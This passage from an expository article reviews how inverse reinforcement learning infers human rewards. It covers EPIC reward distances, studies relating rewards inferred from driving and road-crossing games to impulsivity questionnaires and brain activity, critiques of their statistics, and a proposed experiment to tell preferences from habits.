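For the shopper, the adjusted rewards are as follows, leaving out the constant, which does not affect the correlation.

| Step | True reward | Log-policy reward | True, adjusted | Log-policy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | −1.41 | 0.5 | −0.56 |
| Go | −1 | −0.28 | 0.5 | −0.56 |
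| Buy | 2 | −0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | −2.13 | −1 | −1 |

If the four steps count equally, the correlation is 0.75 and the distance is 0.35. The two rewards produce the same behaviour while the shop is open, but EPIC treats rewards as equivalent only if the same behaviour is best under both, whatever the transition probabilities. If every trip failed, staying in would be best under the true reward, but going out would be best under the log-policy reward. The distance would be 0 if the shopper received her bonus only on reaching the shop.

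Two reward functions with an EPIC distance of 0 can still give different choice probabilities. Doubling all the shopper's rewards leaves the distance at 0 because EPIC removes differences in scale, but it makes her go more often because the softmax probabilities depend on scale.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, even in a new environment, provided the comparison covers the steps the agent would take. The limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 1 or −1, a distance of 0.1 guarantees at best a loss of no more than 16 out of a possible 20. EPIC also sets no lower limit on the loss, so a reward at a large distance may do no harm. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later family of measures, which *STARC* (2023) introduced, limits the loss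 both above and below. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses the same acronym for a different measure, which corrects for scale and a constant shift but not for shaping.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined four methods that repeatedly revise a reward for simulated robots. Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, and a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward had almost no correlation with the robots' scores (−0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another).

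*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learned and true rewards for a simulated arm that reaches for a target in more than one posture. The true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target. Rewards learned from a single posture were far from the true reward, and combining them brought the result closer. An analyst who watches one person could likewise mistake that person's way of doing something for part of their goal.

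### Training the model again

Two runs on the same data can produce different rewards, although Kim and colleagues found similar rewards across runs in their analysis of the driving game. A reward that changed completely between runs could not explain the driver's decisions. But agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the reward belongs to the person, because all the runs share the same data, features and planning model. Similarly, two observers who both assume that the commuter considers only the ride in front of her will agree that she dislikes cycling, even if that assumption is wrong.

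Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be correct. This helps only if the techniques do not share an error.

A more demanding test compares rewards learned from separate samples of the same person's behaviour. The EPIC distance is poorly suited to this because its averages include steps that nobody takes. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and finishing squares, but someone who moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves, so a neural network's rewards for the other pairs are guesses. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces a distance that is less sensitive to missing steps.

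The researchers tested this by inferring several rewards for each of a number of agents, each from a different batch of behaviour. A classifier then tried to identify the agent behind each new reward by finding the most similar known rewards. With AIRL rewards inferred from recordings of people playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it was right 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent when the researchers did not correct for shaping. On a set of robot-handling tasks that included human demonstrations, the figures were 91.8 and 85.9 per cent. The rewards therefore contain something consistent about each agent. However, habits are consistent too, so the agents might be just as easy to identify from cloned policies.

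### Probing what a reward responds to

A researcher can investigate what a stable reward represents by changing its inputs and observing the output, as Rusu and Praturu did to look for interactions between museum exhibits. Kim and colleagues instead compared the rewards for two actions in the same situation, which cancels anything the model adds equally to every action there. In the driving game, both the reward and people's choices favoured doing nothing over accelerating, but the reward did so less strongly at every distance from the car in front.

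The same comparison can help show whether a reward merely restates the policy. If a reward is the log of the policy, the difference in reward between two actions equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. In the pedestrian game, the typical rank correlation between the difference in learned reward and people's log-odds of moving forward was only 0.55 to 0.61. The learned reward was therefore not an exact copy of the policy, although incomplete training and noise in the estimated odds could also lower the correlation.

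### Impulsive drivers on a simulated highway

A third kind of evidence comes from measures that were not used to fit the reward. The museum check on which exhibits people visited together only partly qualifies, because it used the same recorded visits as the fitting. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire as a separate measure in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*. To their knowledge, this was the first study to use deep IRL to examine how people differ in a psychological trait.

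The trait was impulsivity. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires and laboratory tasks, but the two sets of results barely agree. Lee and colleagues suspected that the usual tasks were too simple, so they built the driving game that Kim and colleagues later reanalysed. The participants were 47 students at Seoul National University, aged 18 to 33. Driving twice as fast earned four times as many points per second. A crash lost the driver 200 points and ended the episode. Otherwise, the episode ended when the fuel ran out after 60 seconds.

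The students also filled in the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale and did two standard tasks. A delay-discounting task measures how much people prefer smaller, earlier payments to larger, later ones, and a go/no-go task measures how often they respond when they should hold back. The table shows how strongly each behavioural measure correlated with the questionnaire.

| Measure | Correlation with questionnaire |
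|---|---|
| Average score in the driving game | −0.46 |
| Number of cars overtaken | −0.35 |
| Number of crashes | 0.15 |
| Average speed | 0.08 |
| Average distance from the car ahead | 0.08 |
| Delay discounting | 0.01 |
| Go/no-go errors | 0.07 |

More impulsive students scored lower in the game, while the standard tasks showed almost no relationship with the questionnaire.

The researchers then trained a separate AIRL model for each driver. Each model used 11 numbers as input, including the driver's speed and lane and the distance to other cars in each lane. On average, the rewards were high at low to moderate speeds with some space ahead, and lowest at top speed right behind another car. The models predicted actions with a mean accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.2 for guessing among the five actions, but they predicted braking poorly.

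Rewards differed with impulsivity in a few situations. More impulsive drivers had higher rewards for driving at top speed close behind another car and, less intuitively, for driving fairly slowly with a long gap ahead. They also had higher rewards between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before overtaking (a correlation of 0.46) if they had just changed lanes to do it, but not if the other car simply fell behind. Reward also correlated with impulsivity, at 0.38, at the moment of a crash after braking, and Lee and colleagues concluded that impulsive drivers disliked having to slow down.

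Finally, they predicted the questionnaire scores from three measures based on these rewards. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the real scores, compared with 0.48 for predictions from five ordinary measures of performance.

### Chance, skill and ordinary summaries

The correlation of 0.72 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the three reward measures for their correlation with the questionnaire in the same 47 people. They had examined 196 correlations: 121 for combinations of speed and distance, 42 for moments around overtaking and 33 for moments before crashes. Ten passed their threshold of about 0.35. About three would pass by chance if the 196 were independent, but neighbouring moments have similar rewards, so chance results tend to come in clusters.

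If someone gave each student 196 random numbers and kept the three most closely related to the questionnaire scores, those three together would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the scores. The real measures overlap, so selection should inflate their correlation less, but measuring the inflation would require testing a new group of drivers.

Skill could also produce the link. A driver who reacts slowly will often end up close behind another car at high speed without wanting to be there. A model that assumes she plans well will infer that she likes being there. Lee and colleagues found that adding the five performance measures to the rewards did not improve the predictions. This suggests that the rewards already contain the relevant information in the score, but does not show that the information is about preferences.

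Comparing people with similar scores is a better check. When Kim and colleagues controlled for score, the link between anxiety and inferred planning depth weakened.

Even if skill is not responsible, the comparison favours rewards because the reward measures describe particular moments, such as a second and a half before overtaking, while the performance measures are averages over the whole game. It would be fairer to compare the reward measures with how often each driver accelerated or changed lanes at those moments, or with the probabilities that a cloned policy assigns to those actions.

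The same problem affects a larger study from the same laboratory, Jeong and Ahn (2026), in *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*. They trained one AIRL model for each of 309 adults playing a road-crossing game, 55 in Korea and 254 in the United States, and predicted answers to a 30-item questionnaire about taking risks. Kim and colleagues' pedestrian data came from this project. On people left out of the fitting, the correlations were:

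- 0.22 using summaries of behaviour, such as the share of episodes with a collision;
- 0.31 using inferred rewards for specific actions in specific situations, such as stepping forward as a car approaches in the next lane;
- 0.33 using both.

These correlations are much lower than 0.72, but they come from a different game and questionnaire. The test group was a fifth of the sample, or about 62 people, so each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction. The rewards may predict risk-taking slightly better than the summaries, but the advantage could come from looking at specific situations rather than from inferring a reward.

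### Rewards and brain activity

Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether the drivers experienced the inferred rewards, and proposed comparing those rewards with brain activity. Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024) did this in a preliminary study, *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, in which ten students played the game in a brain scanner. The striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, became more active when drivers overtook and less active when they crashed.

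The researchers averaged the inferred rewards and the brain signals over all ten people, from 12 seconds before overtaking to 12 seconds after. The correlation between the two curves was 0.76 in the dorsal caudate, part of the striatum, and 0.49 in two other parts. The researchers found no comparably strong relationship around crashes, even though the striatum responded to them.

The reported p-values, below 0.0001, are hard to accept. Each scan took 1.2 seconds, so 24 seconds allow about 20 scans. Even if the scans were independent, a correlation of 0.49 across 20 of them would have a p-value of about 0.03, and successive scans are far from independent. Any quantity that rises and falls around overtaking, including a simple marker for the event, would also match the signal to some extent. The evidence would be more convincing if the inferred reward predicted which overtakes produce a stronger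 response, or which drivers respond more, after accounting for the event itself.

The group planned to scan up to 50 people. In 2026, Jeong and Ahn still cited the ten-person study for the link with neural responses, and Kim and colleagues listed brain recordings as future work.

### An experiment to separate preferences from habits

Deliberately changing the circumstances is the strongest test because a preference and a habit can lead to different behaviour in the new situation. A player who usually overtakes slow cars in a driving game may want to get ahead, enjoy the manoeuvre, or change lanes out of habit whenever a slow car appears. An experimenter could add two kinds of road to the game. On one, a line of slow cars is visible further on, so overtaking gains no time. The other has no traffic but has cones that she can weave around, also without gaining time.

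| Explanation | Overtaking gains no time | Empty road with cones |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to get ahead | She overtakes less | She drives straight |
| She enjoys the manoeuvre | She overtakes as before | She weaves |
| She has a habit | She overtakes as before | She drives straight |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The researcher would fit a reward and a cloned policy to ordinary driving, and record what each predicts for the new roads before anyone drives on them. Refitting the reward afterwards would make the test uninformative, since some reward could always fit the new behaviour.

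The drivers must also know about the change. The experimenter could explain the new roads and ask a few questions to check that the drivers understand. Mixing the new roads with ordinary stretches would keep the old habit in practice, and a comparison group that stays on ordinary roads would show the effects of boredom and fatigue.

Suppose the driver overtakes at 75 per cent of opportunities on ordinary roads, and her inferred reward predicts that she will overtake at 50 per cent when doing so gains no time. With 40 opportunities of the second kind, the observed share would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 50 per cent from 75 per cent for one person.

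The researcher could test whether the reward is specific to one driver by using other drivers' rewards to predict her response. If another driver's reward predicts it as well as her own does, her reward describes the game, or people in general. Repeating the test a month later without refitting the rewards would show whether her preference lasts.

The game awards points for speed, so a driver who tries to get ahead may only be following instructions. To check, the experimenter could tell some drivers that points no longer count and see who still overtakes.
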